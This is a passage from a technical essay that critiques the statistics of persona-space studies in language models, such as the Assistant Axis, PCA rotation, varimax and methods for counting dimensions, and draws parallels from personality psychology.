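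Suppose that keeping an AI identity shifts a role vector by a distance δ in some direction, and that a share f of the vectors is shifted this way. The shift then adds f(1 − f)δ² to the variance in that direction. If every role yielded a fully played vector for Gemma, f is 173/448, or 0.39, and the shift adds 0.24δ². The most it could add is 0.25δ², when half the vectors are shifted. With only fully played vectors, it would add nothing.

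The doubling also interacts with the choice of roles. Lu and colleagues observed that models usually kept their AI identity when playing a researcher, a debugger or a lawyer. The "somewhat" vectors are therefore probably most common among the roles at the Assistant end, so AI identity and professional manner would vary together.

The doubling is unlikely to explain PC1 completely. Llama had the fewest doubled roles and Qwen the most, yet their loadings on PC1 correlate above 0.92. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, PC1 again had Assistant-like qualities at one end. Rerunning the PCA with one fully played vector per role could settle the matter. If the default stays near the end of PC1, the doubling did not distort the result. The average distance on PC1 between the two versions of each doubled role, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", would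 show how much of the axis consists of AI identity alone.

### One cast for every model

The correlation of 0.92 doesn't rule out an artifact of the character list, since all three models played the same characters under the same prompts. One model could play the characters from two independently written lists, which would give two PC1s in the same activation space. The angle between them would measure the effect of the list.

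Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) came close to this experiment in *The Granularity Axis*. They used Lu and colleagues' 240 questions but chose 75 social roles on five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global figures such as the president of the World Bank. PC1 now ran from individuals to institutions. In Qwen 3 32B, a model both studies used, PC1 accounted for 46 per cent of the variance and had a cosine of 0.98 with the difference between the high-level and low-level roles. The default Assistant was nearest to the middle level.

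In the two smaller models that Qin and colleagues studied, this difference had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant contrast vector, so their axis is mostly a different direction. It may be related to the PC2 that Lu and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama, which separates swarms and hives from teenagers and amateurs, but a nation is a different kind of collective from a hive. Measuring the cosine between their axis and this PC2 in Qwen 3 32B would show whether a secondary axis became the main one when the set of personas changed.

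A third set of roles gave a result different from the first two. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* used eight deceptive roles (such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator), seven honest roles (such as a fact-checker and a whistleblower), and the default Assistant. In Llama 3.2-3B, PC1 separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones, and the default Assistant was near the honest group. The finding also held in an 8B model.

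The default's position on PC1 thus depends on the main contrast within the cast. It is near one end when the cast divides into speakers who resemble the Assistant and speakers who don't, whether they differ in honesty or in a tendency to prophesy. It is near the middle when the main contrast is social scale. Lu and colleagues' cast is much broader than the other two, so its PC1 is more likely to be general, but a broad cast can still be unbalanced.

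### A base model reading someone else's text

Before developers train a language model to be a chatbot, it is a base model, which only continues text. Lu and colleagues argue that the axes of persona space probably exist already at that stage. They gave the base version of Gemma the responses that the chatbot version had written, recorded the base model's activations and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chatbot, and the default was again at one end of PC1. (The extreme roles that the appendix lists for the base model are identical to those that the main text lists for the chatbot. Someone probably swapped two headings, so the Gemma column in the table above may belong to the base model.)

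Both models were processing identical text, which could explain the match on its own. A ghost's monologue and a consultant's memo differ in vocabulary, rhythm and subject, and any model that predicts text well must represent such differences. The result shows that base Gemma can distinguish the chatbot's characters along similar axes, but not that characters it generated itself would vary along them.

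Lu and colleagues also report that the two vectors for any given role had a cosine above 0.99, but they do not say whether they subtracted the average role first. Without that step, vectors can be almost parallel because of what all roles share. Suppose the shared part has length 10 and each role adds its own perpendicular part of length 1. Two roles whose own parts are perpendicular to each other would still have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99. Comparing different roles, such as the base model's pirate and the chatbot's librarian, would help show how much of the reported similarity comes from the shared part.

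The most direct control is to build role vectors from text the base model writes itself. A researcher could start a script or an interview with each character and have base Gemma continue it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues offer related evidence from 17 checkpoints, or saved stages, of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, where vectors for the four personas they studied appeared early and stayed stable. They could not build a vector at checkpoints whose output was incoherent or failed to express the persona, so reading alone was not enough there. These results support an early origin for individual persona vectors, but four vectors can't show whether the main axis of a large cast is closeness to the Assistant.

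A second control would hold the text constant and vary the role, as Qin and colleagues did for social scale in two 8B models. They put the same prewritten answer after every role prompt and recorded the activations while the model processed it. The roles still lined up from individual to institution, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, so the order did not depend on differences in the answers' wording. But in a related test with matched roles, social scale and its interactions with emotion and formality explained only 4 and 15 per cent of the remaining variation during the shared answer, compared with 94 and 74 per cent at the end of the role prompt.

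The axis can change in direction as well as strength. In Qwen3-8B, the axis at the end of the role prompt had a cosine of 0.16 with the axis from ordinary responses, although both put the roles in nearly the same order. A version of this test for the Assistant Axis should therefore compare directions as well as rankings. If PC1 disappeared when the model processed the same answer for every role, most of the published axis's prominence would come from differences in the response text.

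### What lies far from the Assistant

Distance from the Assistant is a single number, so very different personas can be equally far from it. Lu and colleagues found that playing an angel moved a model about as far along the contrast vector as playing a demon, but the model playing the demon was more likely to give harmful answers to later questions. Across all roles and questions, position on the vector correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52).

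Studies with more personas also suggest that characters far from the Assistant have little in common. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three quarters of the personas came from a collection of varied descriptions and the rest from literature. They subtracted the activation under a neutral prompt, so each vector represented how a persona differed from the default. Teachers, doctors and engineers formed dense clusters, whereas fictional characters were in isolated neighbourhoods. The pattern held when Xu and colleagues compared regions with the same density of personas, so it is not just a result of how many professionals were included. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, the honest and other harmless roles likewise clustered more tightly than the harmful ones.

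If the cloud is compact at one end and scattered at the other, PC1 can measure distance from the compact end without measuring any trait that the scattered characters share. Straight-line distance would also be only a rough guide to how alike two characters are. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking which of two personas behaved more like a third. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance predicted the answer correctly 62 per cent of the time and distance along the curved cloud 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

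Characters may also keep more of the Assistant than their position suggests. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of learned features, to compare three situations in Gemma 3 4B. The model answered as the default Assistant, played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote stories containing characters. At the three layers they examined, role-play shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the Assistant, while stories shared only 1, 7 and 4.

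Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-playing model keeps a core of Assistant features and adds an immersed style and role-specific material, while story characters lack that core. They confirmed the main findings in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from four roles and a set of emotionally charged conversations, but it gives "distance from the Assistant" two possible meanings. A model could move along the axis because its Assistant features weaken or because its immersion deepens, and a single coordinate would not distinguish the two.

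The models role-played all 275 of Lu and colleagues' characters, so the set may include no character without the Assistant core. A researcher could test whether the axis measures that core by having the same models narrate stories about the same bards, ghosts and consultants, then projecting the characters' lines onto PC1 and the contrast vector. If the axis does measure the core, even a consultant in a story should land far from the default Assistant. If the story's consultant lands near the role-played one, the axis has more to do with how consultants talk.

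## Rotation: when a space does not fix its own axes

Lu and colleagues named PC1, PC2 and PC3 after the roles at their ends. Other axes in the same space would have had different roles at their ends, and so different names. Psychologists have argued about this choice of axes, or rotation, since the 1930s.

### Why every rotation fits equally well

Let X be the centred table of vectors, with one row per trait. A model with k factors approximates it as

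X ≈ F Lᵀ,

where F holds each trait's position on the factors and L holds the factors' directions in activation space. Take any orthogonal matrix R, which turns axes without stretching them, so that R Rᵀ is the identity matrix. Replace F with FR and L with LR:

(FR)(LR)ᵀ = F R Rᵀ Lᵀ = F Lᵀ.

The product is exactly the same, so no measure of fit can favour one rotation over another.

PCA removes this freedom by requiring the directions to be perpendicular and the positions along them to be uncorrelated. If the eigenvalues all differ, only one set of axes satisfies both requirements (apart from signs), and by convention the axis with the most variance comes first. These requirements are convenient, but the causes at work inside a model may not satisfy them.

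The four traits from the example in the background section show the difference. PC1 was pleasantness, with variance 8, and PC2 was liveliness, with variance 2. Dividing each position by its component's standard deviation puts the traits at the corners of a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees then gives a different pair, which we can call cheer and gentleness.

| Trait | Pleasantness | Liveliness | Cheer | Gentleness |
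|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| gentle | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| gloomy | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| quarrelsome | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Both pairs reproduce the trait vectors exactly. The imaginary model might combine two yes-or-no qualities, pleasant and lively, or it might have one dial for cheer and another for gentleness, where each trait depends on only one of them. If the dials are the real causes, PC1 is the sum of their directions in activation space, (3, 1) and (1, 3). It has the most variance because those directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.6.

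In real models, the directions of greatest variance can miss a trait. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared two ways of finding directions for the Big Five traits. Regression found the direction that best predicted each trait score, and singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, found the directions of greatest variance. At the last token, the two sets of directions were almost perpendicular. Rotating the leading components among themselves can't fix this, because the rotated components still span the same space.

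### Eigenvalue gaps

How reproducible PCA's axes are depends on the eigenvalue gap, the difference in variance between neighbouring components. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far a component can turn when the data change. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a convenient form. If S is the original covariance matrix and S′ the changed one, the angle θ between the old and new component j satisfies

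sin θ ≤ 2‖S′ − S‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

Here ‖S′ − S‖ is the largest change in variance along any single direction. No component has more variance than PC1, so the only relevant gap is the one between PC1 and PC2.

Suppose a space has three dimensions, and a small change in the data raises the covariance between the first two axes from 0 to 0.5. The size of this change, ‖S′ − S‖, is 0.5.

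| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of PC1, PC2 and PC3 | 8, 2, 0.5 | 5.2, 4.8, 0.5 |
| Gap between PC1 and PC2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Davis–Kahan limit on the turn of PC1 | 9.6° | no limit |
| Actual turn of PC1 | 4.7° | 34° |

With the narrow gap, another change of the same size could make PC1 and PC2 swap places by moving 0.5 of variance from one axis to the other. The plane they span is much more stable. Its stability depends on the gap between PC2 and PC3, which is 4.3 here, and Yu and colleagues' general theorem implies that a change of size 0.5 can tilt the plane by at most about 19 degrees. The two changes described here don't tilt it at all.

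A wide gap protects an axis only against small changes. Removing "quarrelsome" from the list of four traits rotated PC1 by 17 degrees despite a gap of 6, because it changed the variance along one direction by about 2.4.

New questions, a stricter judge or a different list of roles can all change the covariance matrix in a persona study. If 275 roles were a random sample from a normally distributed population, the standard error of each component's variance would be about √(2/275), or 8.5 per cent of its value. Two components whose variances differ by less than a tenth could then easily mix or swap places with a new list. Real lists are not random samples, so the uncertainty could well be larger.

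Narrow gaps in variance between components might explain some of the disagreement between models. Lu and colleagues' PC3, for example, matched only loosely between Qwen and Llama. The two models could have different structures, or they could share a subspace in which PC3 and PC4 have nearly equal variance and mix differently in each model. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by checking how well the roles' positions on Qwen's first five components, taken together, predict their positions on Llama's.

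### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that makes each variable depend on as few factors as possible, a pattern called simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints the five rules he published in 1947. Applied to traits, the rules require every trait to have a zero loading on at least one factor and every factor to have several zero loadings. For any two factors, several traits should load on one but not the other, few should load on both, and, when there are four or more factors, many should load on neither. A plot of two such factors shows points spread along each axis and clustered at the origin.

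Thurstone rotated the axes by hand, judged the plots by eye, and was surprised that such a plausible idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". But Thurstone also conceded that when the points fill a circle evenly, no placement of the axes is convincing.

In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned this preference into a formula, varimax, which is still the most popular way to compute a rotation. It chooses R to maximise

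V = Σ [ mean(f⁴) − (mean(f²))² ],

where the sum runs over the factors and f stands for the entries in one column of FR. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared entries, which is high when a few entries are large and the rest are near zero. For pleasantness and liveliness, every squared entry is 1, so V is 0. For cheer and gentleness, the squared entries are 2, 0, 2 and 0, and V reaches its maximum of 2. Varimax therefore chooses cheer and gentleness.

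Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated. Oblique rotation drops that condition by replacing R with any invertible matrix T:

(FT)(T⁻¹Lᵀ) = F Lᵀ.

The fit is again unchanged, but the factors may now correlate. This suits causes that tend to occur together, for example if cheerful characters are often kind as well. But there are even more solutions to choose from, and any correlations between the factors need their own explanation.

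### When varimax finds real factors

Many statisticians have regarded rotation as a matter of taste. Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Rohe and Zeng reply that the Gaussian is the exception. James Clerk Maxwell published a theorem in 1860 showing that a cloud of independent variables looks the same from every angle only if the variables are Gaussian. Independent factors with any other distribution give the cloud streaks or corners that can reveal the axes. A covariance matrix contains only squares and products, so it can't capture these shapes, but the fourth powers in varimax can.

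Rohe and Zeng prove that, with enough data, varimax applied to principal components recovers the true factors, up to their order and signs. The proof assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution, and that the factors are independent of one another and heavy-tailed, or leptokurtic. A factor is leptokurtic if its kurtosis, the average fourth power of its deviations from the mean divided by the square of its variance, is above 3, the Gaussian value. Any factor that is exactly zero for more than five sixths of the rows, but not for all of them, meets this condition. So when Thurstone looked for streaks, he was in effect checking for heavy tails.

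Rohe and Zeng demonstrate the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of 102,660 words each contains. The streaks run diagonally across plots of the principal components and along the axes after varimax.

Persona data may not meet these conditions. A yes-or-no feature has a kurtosis above 3 only if fewer than 21 per cent or more than 79 per cent of the rows have it. Speaking in verse is probably rare enough to qualify. Keeping an AI identity might not qualify, because its kurtosis would be 1.2 if it applied to 39 per cent of Gemma's role vectors, as estimated in the last section.

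When independent factors have a kurtosis below 3, the true axes minimise V, so varimax rotates away from them. This could have happened with the four traits. Pleasantness and liveliness are independent there, since each combination of their values occurs once, and each has a kurtosis of 1. The theorem doesn't apply to cheer and gentleness either. They are not independent, because a trait with a non-zero value on one always has zero on the other, and their kurtosis is only 2. Varimax selecting cheer and gentleness is evidence for them only if there is already reason to think that the causes are sparse.

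Independence also fails if characters belong to discrete types, because belonging to one type rules out the others. Rohe and Zeng show that varimax can still recover such clusters if the researcher skips centring, but centring is standard in persona studies. If persona space consists of separate regions, as Beckmann and Butlin propose, applying varimax after the usual centring could give biased axes.

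Varimax will also find little structure if a character's position is the sum of hundreds of independent features, as in Thomson's model, because the distribution of positions will be close to Gaussian. A researcher could test this by rotating the role vectors and comparing the kurtosis of the result with that of Gaussian data rotated in the same way.

*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines whether varimax still works as the factors become less heavy-tailed or more numerous. Both conditions matter for an analysis of 275 roles with perhaps 19 components. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) computes the factors one at a time but still assumes they are independent and heavy-tailed.

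Independent component analysis (ICA), a method from signal processing, is closely related to varimax. Its classic use is to recover several voices from microphones that each record a mixture of them, by finding combinations of the recordings that are independent and non-Gaussian. The usual ICA theory assumes little or no noise, whereas Rohe and Zeng's theorem allows a lot. Some versions of ICA also work when the components have light tails. For the four traits, these versions would give pleasantness and liveliness, while varimax gives cheer and gentleness. The choice between such criteria already matters for language models, because researchers have started to report rotated factors for trained adapters, and sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption of sparsity.

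### Eysenck against Gray

Psychologists have also used evidence from outside the factor analysis to choose a rotation. Hans Eysenck first factor-analysed the symptoms of war "neurotics", then looked for biological causes of the resulting dimensions, including extraversion and neuroticism. He proposed that introverts have a more easily aroused cortex, and linked neuroticism to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. Jeffrey Gray worked in the other direction, from experiments on animal brains and behaviour to personality.

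Gray kept Eysenck's plane but rotated the axes. Pickering and Corr (2008), in *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality*, call the new axes anxiety, or sensitivity to punishment, and impulsivity, or sensitivity to reward. On this account, extraversion is the balance between the two sensitivities and neuroticism is their combined strength. Pickering and Corr put the rotation at about 30 degrees, while Zinbarg and Revelle (1989), in *Personality and Conditioning*, put it at 45. At 30 degrees, extraversion and impulsivity would correlate 0.87, so an experiment would have to distinguish between two very similar predictors.

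Zinbarg and Revelle say that researchers can decide between the theories by studying behaviour, but not with psychometrics. Both theories predict that introverts learn better than extraverts from signals of punishment. Eysenck expected introverts to learn better from signals of reward too, whereas Gray expected extraverts to.

Eysenck relied mainly on classical conditioning experiments, such as training people to blink at a signal, and argued that introverts learn faster when arousal is low or moderate. The results were mixed. Impulsivity often predicted conditioning when sociability, the core of extraversion, did not, which favours Gray's axes.

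Gray's main evidence was that anti-anxiety drugs changed animals' reactions to signals of punishment and to the absence of an expected reward, but left their reactions to reward largely unchanged. Defining anxiety as whatever anti-anxiety drugs change risks circularity. Pickering and Corr answer that newer drugs with different pharmacology and side effects changed the same behaviours.

Zinbarg and Revelle ran four experiments in which people learned when to respond and when to hold back. Performance was more strongly and consistently associated with impulsivity and anxiety than with extraversion and neuroticism. But high anxiety hindered learning more in impulsive people than in others, and in two experiments it helped the less impulsive. Gray's theory does not predict this pattern, because it treats the two sensitivities as independent.

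We can use experiments like these to choose a rotation only if we also prefer simpler explanations. If performance is a weighted sum of impulsivity and anxiety, it is also a weighted sum of extraversion and neuroticism. Interactions can be rewritten too. When the two pairs of axes are 45 degrees apart, impulsivity × anxiety equals (neuroticism² − extraversion²)/2. Impulsivity and anxiety may describe the results more briefly, but both pairs can predict them equally well.

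The drug studies are better evidence because they change the system directly, as steering does in a language model, but their results are less convincing in humans. *Differentiating anxiety from fear* (Lippold, Ettinger and colleagues, 2020) notes that few human studies have tested Gray's theory, and that in earlier human work the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam affected both fear and anxiety. Under the theory, it should affect only anxiety.

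Gray's axes may not be perpendicular either. In a questionnaire study, *The relationship between Gray's and Eysenck's personality spaces* confirmed that anxiety lies at an angle to neuroticism, but found signs that impulsivity and anxiety are not perpendicular to each other. The evidence that led Gray to move the axes eventually led him to split one of them. In 2000, he and Neil McNaughton revised the theory to separate fear from anxiety, so sensitivity to punishment now involves two brain systems instead of one.

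### Two maps of mood

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about mood. In 1980 James Russell arranged emotion words in a circle with two axes: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from sleepy to excited. Five years later David Watson and Auke Tellegen preferred axes at 45 degrees to these, which they obtained with varimax: positive affect, from dull to enthusiastic, and negative affect, from calm to distressed. In the worked example, pleasantness and liveliness resemble Russell's axes, while cheer and (reversed) gentleness resemble Watson and Tellegen's.

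Supporters of valence and arousal appealed to bodily reactions. When people looked at emotional pictures, activity in their frowning and smiling muscles mostly followed how pleasant the pictures were, while how much they sweated followed how arousing the pictures were. Supporters of positive and negative affect appealed to personality and motivation, because positive affect goes with extraversion and negative affect with neuroticism.

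Gray's theory seemed to supply a mechanism for Watson and Tellegen's axes. Pickering and Corr relate the brain's approach system to positive affect and, in the original theory, the fight/flight system to negative affect. *Internal and external validity of the brief version*, a study of a personality questionnaire, also connects the approach system with Tellegen's factor of Positive Emotionality. But the match is incomplete, because the study reports that Tellegen paired Gray's inhibition system with a dimension other than Negative Emotionality.

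The two bodies of evidence are compatible, since skin and facial muscles may respond to one pair of axes while motivation depends on another. Similarly, one direction in a language model might control how formal its sentences are, while another, 45 degrees away, controls whether it agrees to a request. Each direction would be a privileged axis for one behaviour, but not for the plane as a whole.

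### Are Big Five vectors orthogonal?

Most random vectors in a space as large as a language model's are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.03 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 896 dimensions, and 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some researchers claim to have found natural axes because their trait vectors are nearly perpendicular, but we should expect a cosine near zero from any two unrelated vectors, whether or not they have anything to do with personality.

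The Big Five trait vectors in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) are not orthogonal in any useful sense, although the paper describes them as "approximately orthogonal". The paper uses separate vectors for the two ends of each trait in Qwen2.5-7B. Opposite ends had negative cosines, as expected, but several pairs from different traits also overlapped strongly: calm and dependable had a cosine of 0.751, calm and careless −0.714, outgoing and careless 0.635, and nervous and careless 0.601. A cosine of 0.751 is about 45 standard deviations from what random directions would give.

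Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text. They might also come from the model's default Assistant persona. Without steering, the model scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable, so the vectors for both traits may partly point from unusual behaviour back to the default. Removing the Assistant Axis from every vector and recalculating the cosines would test this.

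They also tested independence through steering, holding the outgoing vector at a fixed strength while varying the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Extraversion scores never moved more than 1.2 points from their starting value, while agreeableness rose by up to 7.4 points and fell by up to 5.7. This is good evidence that compassion has little effect on extraversion in that model, but it covers only one pair of traits. In a pair that overlaps more strongly, steering that raised the score for nervous from 13 to 97 also raised the score for careless from 3 to 18.

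When Feng and colleagues added the inventive and nervous vectors, the side effect on carelessness was the sum of the side effects each vector had alone. They take such results as evidence that trait vectors form a coherent algebra. They may be right, but effects can add up this way whether or not the vectors are perpendicular.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, reached the opposite conclusion about orthogonality. Of their five trait vectors, neuroticism had negative cosines with all the others, the lowest being −0.554 with agreeableness. Cosines among the other four ranged from 0.036, for conscientiousness and extraversion, to 0.682, for extraversion and openness. If neuroticism is reversed to make emotional stability, all ten cosines are positive and average 0.39, and a single direction accounts for at least 51 per cent of the vectors' total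 squared length. Forcing all the vectors to be perpendicular made steering much weaker, apparently because the overlap contributed to it, so Bhandari and colleagues separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) partly builds orthogonality into its method. Wang trained a small network on top of Qwen2.5-0.5B to predict Big Five scores and penalized it when the five directions it used were not perpendicular. Five perpendicular directions fit easily into 896 dimensions, so satisfying the penalty reveals little about the model. As evidence for orthogonality, Wang offers a t-SNE plot, which keeps similar points close together in two dimensions but doesn't preserve angles, and reports no cosines.

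Even a correctly measured cosine depends on how the researcher defines the vectors. In the example with four traits, subtracting gloomy from cheerful and quarrelsome from gentle gives two directions with a cosine of 0.6. Using regression to predict cheer and gentleness from the same four points gives directions with a cosine of −0.6. Yet the traits' positions on cheer and gentleness are uncorrelated. A cosine alone therefore can't establish that traits are independent, even when the vectors are perpendicular.

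Random directions are also too lenient a comparison for overlaps. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even meaningless vectors can have sizeable cosines. If most of the variation were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, a typical chance cosine would be about 1/√50, or 0.14. A better comparison would be to shuffle the trait labels on the responses and rebuild the vectors many times. Overlaps of 0.6 or 0.7 would probably still exceed those from shuffled labels. Establishing independence would also require repeating Feng and colleagues' steering experiment for every pair of traits, starting from scores far enough from 0 and 100 to move in both directions.

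## How many dimensions there are

Rotating the axes of a subspace leaves their number unchanged, so researchers must choose that number separately. O'Connor (2000), in *SPSS and SAS programs for determining the number of components*, calls this the crucial decision, because other choices usually make little difference once the number is right. Researchers who keep too few components merge separate dimensions, as Tom Swift merged density and cost. Those who keep too many split real dimensions and may find meaning in trivial components.

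Rules for counting dimensions give different results partly because they measure different things. For the trait vectors of Geng and colleagues, one rule gives 2 dimensions, another about 5 and a third 21.

### Variance thresholds and scree plots

The simplest rule keeps enough components to reach a fixed share of the total variance, which Lu and colleagues set at 70 per cent. Geng and colleagues report that PC1 accounts for 36.6 per cent of the variance, PC2 for 22 per cent and PC3 for less than 10, and that it takes 21 components to reach 90 per cent. Since no component explains more than the one before it, these figures imply that reaching 70 per cent takes between four and nine components.

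| Vectors | Model | Number of vectors | Components needed for 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles (Lu and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Roles (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Roles (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |
| Traits (Lu and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B | 239 | 4 |
| Traits (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen 3 32B | 240 | 4 |
| Traits (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 240 | 7 |
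| Traits (Geng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 385 | between 4 and 9 |

A threshold is a way to measure compression, or how many numbers per role we need to approximate the vectors to a given accuracy. The 70 per cent threshold is a convention, and other choices give very different counts. The counts are also hard to compare across models. Llama needs nearly five times as many components as Gemma for roles, but fewer than twice as many for traits. If Llama simply represented character in finer detail, we would expect a similar gap for roles and traits, so part of the difference probably comes from the roles or from noise in their vectors.

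A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher keeps the components that come before the curve flattens. Geng and colleagues' curve drops sharply after PC2, so they describe two dominant components. Such a drop should also make the plane of PC1 and PC2 fairly stable, by the Davis–Kahan argument, but it doesn't show that the smaller components are noise.

Many eigenvalue spectra have no single break. *Big Two Supplemental Tables* gives ten eigenvalues for self-ratings in a Polish study of trait words. The first six are about 9.4, 8.0, 4.5, 4.2, 3.2 and 2.6, and the other four are between 1.7 and 2. The curve falls steeply after the second value, falls again after the fourth and flattens after the sixth, so a researcher could defend two, four or six factors. O'Connor reports that even experts read scree plots unreliably. Saucier (2022), in *Intimations of a New Paradigm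 for Lexical Studies in Psychology*, adds that the answer can depend on how stretched the graph is.

### Parallel analysis and its missing respondents

Even unrelated variables produce some large eigenvalues in a finite sample. Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed estimating this effect from random numbers and subtracting it. In parallel analysis, the modern version of this idea, the researcher generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and calculates their eigenvalues. Components are kept, starting with the largest, until a real eigenvalue no longer exceeds the random eigenvalue of the same rank. Horn compared each eigenvalue with the random average, while researchers now often use the 95th percentile. In O'Connor's example, a table of eight body measurements from 305 children, two components pass this test.

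The method assumes that the rows are independent cases, which is reasonable for 305 children. In a persona study, the rows are traits that someone chose, and the columns are activation coordinates that vary together. A random table ignores both facts. With 385 rows and 3,584 independent columns, its largest component accounts for only about

(1 + √(385/3584))² / 385 = 0.46 per cent

of the variance, which is very easy to beat. Suppose that a model's activations vary evenly over just 50 dimensions, and that 385 meaningless vectors point in random directions among them. Each of the 50 resulting components would account for between about 0.8 and 3.7 per cent of the variance. Parallel analysis would keep all 50, although the vectors contain no trait structure.

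Some researchers turn the table round and treat the coordinates as the cases. The coordinates aren't independent either, so someone has to guess how many independent cases they are worth. In *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram*, an analysis of 134 trained adapters, the count ran from 4 to 32 as the assumed sample size rose from 150 to 20,000. (The researchers chose nine, and also extracted five for comparison with the Big Five.)

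A researcher could build a fairer baseline by randomly assigning the model's own responses to 385 imaginary traits, rebuilding the vectors and repeating the PCA many times. This would preserve the correlations between coordinates, so any component from the real traits that exceeded the baseline would also exceed the noise from averaging a limited number of responses. The test still wouldn't show whether the component would appear with a different list of traits.

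Velicer's minimum average partial test, which O'Connor also recommends, avoids the problem of sample size because it needs only the table of correlations. The researcher removes PC1 from every variable, calculates the correlations that remain, called partial correlations, and averages their squares. The researcher then repeats this with the first two components removed, then the first three, and so on, and keeps the number of components that gives the lowest average. Past that number, components mostly describe single variables rather than what groups of variables share.

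The ten tests with a thousand random causes, from the discussion of Thomson's dice, are a good trial of Velicer's test. Every pair correlates 0.4, so the average squared correlation starts at 0.16. Removing PC1 lowers it to 0.012, and removing a second component raises it to about 0.028, so Velicer's test counts one dimension. That is the right number for summarising the correlations, but it can't be used to infer how many causes produced them.

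When they err, parallel analysis tends to keep too many components and Velicer's test too few, so O'Connor advises running both. Running both may not help with personas, because trait vectors often overlap strongly, as the Big Five vectors for extraversion and openness did in Bhandari and colleagues' model, and Caron (2019) found that both methods perform poorly when factors are highly correlated.

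### The participation ratio

The participation ratio needs no cut-off. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their shares of the total variance, then

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = 1 / Σp².

Five components with equal variance give 5. The four traits in the background section had component variances of 8 and 2, which give (8 + 2)² / (8² + 2²) = 100/68 ≈ 1.47.

Geng and colleagues report a ratio of 5.16. The first two components contribute 0.366² + 0.22² = 0.182 to the sum of squares. If the remaining 41.4 per cent of the variance were spread over so many components that their squares were negligible, the ratio would be 1/0.182, or about 5.5. PC3 accounts for less than 10 per cent, so the remaining variance is most concentrated with roughly four components of 10 per cent and one of 1.4. These would add 0.040 to the sum and lower the ratio to 4.5. The ratio therefore has to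 fall between 4.5 and 5.5. At the reported value, the components after the second contribute only about 6 per cent of the sum of squares.

The ratio of 5.16 measures how evenly the variance is spread, so it isn't evidence of the Big Five. Two large components with a tail can give about the same ratio as five equal ones, and so can one component with 44 per cent of the variance and a long, thin tail.

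### What noise does to a count

Each role or trait vector is an average over a limited number of responses, so it contains some noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives a formula for the effect on averages of this kind:

measured covariance ≈ true covariance + (σ²/n) I.

Here σ² is the variance of single activations around their average, n is the number of activations averaged, and I is the identity matrix, which adds equal variance in every direction. Lu and colleagues kept role vectors built from as few as ten responses. A vector built from ten has 120 times the noise variance of one built from all 1,200.

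Noise spread thinly over many components can greatly increase the number needed to reach a variance threshold. If four equal dimensions account for all the true differences between 377 role vectors, three of them are enough to pass 70 per cent. If noise then supplies 35 per cent of the measured variance, spread evenly over 376 components, the four real dimensions account for only about 65 per cent. Each further component adds 0.09 per cent, so reaching 70 per cent takes 54 components. The participation ratio rises less, from 4 to 9.3. Llama's 19 components could therefore reflect noisier vectors, more varied characters or both.

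Geng and colleagues report a figure that helps to estimate the noise in their own vectors. For each trait they built up to five separate directions, each from a different pair of fictional characters. Two directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, five such directions together have a reliability of

5 × 0.595 / (1 + 4 × 0.595) = 0.88,

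which would leave about 12 per cent of the variance to the particular characters. If that 12 per cent lay evenly across all 384 components, removing it would lower the participation ratio from 5.16 to about 4.0. But the published spectrum rules out an even spread, because the 363 components after the first 21 would then have to account for more than 11 per cent of the variance, and they account for at most 10. Some of the differences between characters must lie along the leading components, so the right correction is probably smaller.

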